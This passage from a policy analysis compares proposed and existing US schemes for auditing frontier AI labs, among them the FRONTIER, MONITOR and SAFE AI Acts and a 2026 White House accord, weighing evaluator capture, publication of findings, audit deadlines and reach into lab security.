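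Inspectors who work inside a company for years can also come to see things its way. Bank examiners from a federal agency had offices at Wells Fargo, and in 2010 they learned of 700 whistleblower complaints about its sales methods. The agency later found no sign that the examiners had pressed the bank to investigate properly. Wells Fargo later admitted that staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' consent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits this risk by moving its resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years. A lab's evaluators should probably move much sooner, because there are few labs and a lab could offer an evaluator a far higher salary.

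*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar plan, with examiners working inside the labs as they do at banks and nuclear plants. It adds a scale of AI hazards, with safeguards for each level, which civilian, military and intelligence agencies would draw up within six months. The scale would be published, so outsiders could see which level a lab had to meet even if some of the safeguards were secret.

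Government evaluators cannot assure the public of anything if their agency stops them from publishing, as the administration did with most of the Commerce Department's findings on AI models in June. The law would have to require a public verdict. The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues say most of the other measures would take 18 months, which is another weakness.

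### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Hashim and colleagues report that on 3 December a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) named six companies that had agreed to do so and to form internal safety teams: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

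The companies must choose auditors within four weeks, a month before anyone settles the minimum standards for the controls. A company could therefore pick a firm that is good at testing models and then find that the standards emphasise staff vetting or network security. It could also pick a firm that it expects to be lenient.

The accord will cover lab security if the January standards include it. They reasonably could, since controls over who may open a file are internal controls in the ordinary sense. But there is no known penalty for a company that misses a deadline or fails an audit. The administration could put pressure on such a company through contracts or export controls, as it did with Anthropic in June, but outsiders could not tell whether officials were enforcing the standard or punishing a company they disliked. However, the accord is the only one of the four schemes already in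 operation, and its first audits could show whether private firms can get useful access to a lab's security systems.

| Scheme | Who checks | Does it reach lab security? | Could it enforce a classified requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed IVOs | Yes, but mainly through the company's own framework | Not without clearances for the checkers and a further law |
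| MONITOR Act | IVOs, with government approval before release | Only if the regulator makes security a condition of approval | Possibly, but often too late to prevent a theft |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Only if the law or the government's standards cover it | Yes, if Congress gives evaluators that task |
| White House accord | Outside auditors hired by the company | Possibly, depending on the January standards | No, because the commitments are voluntary |
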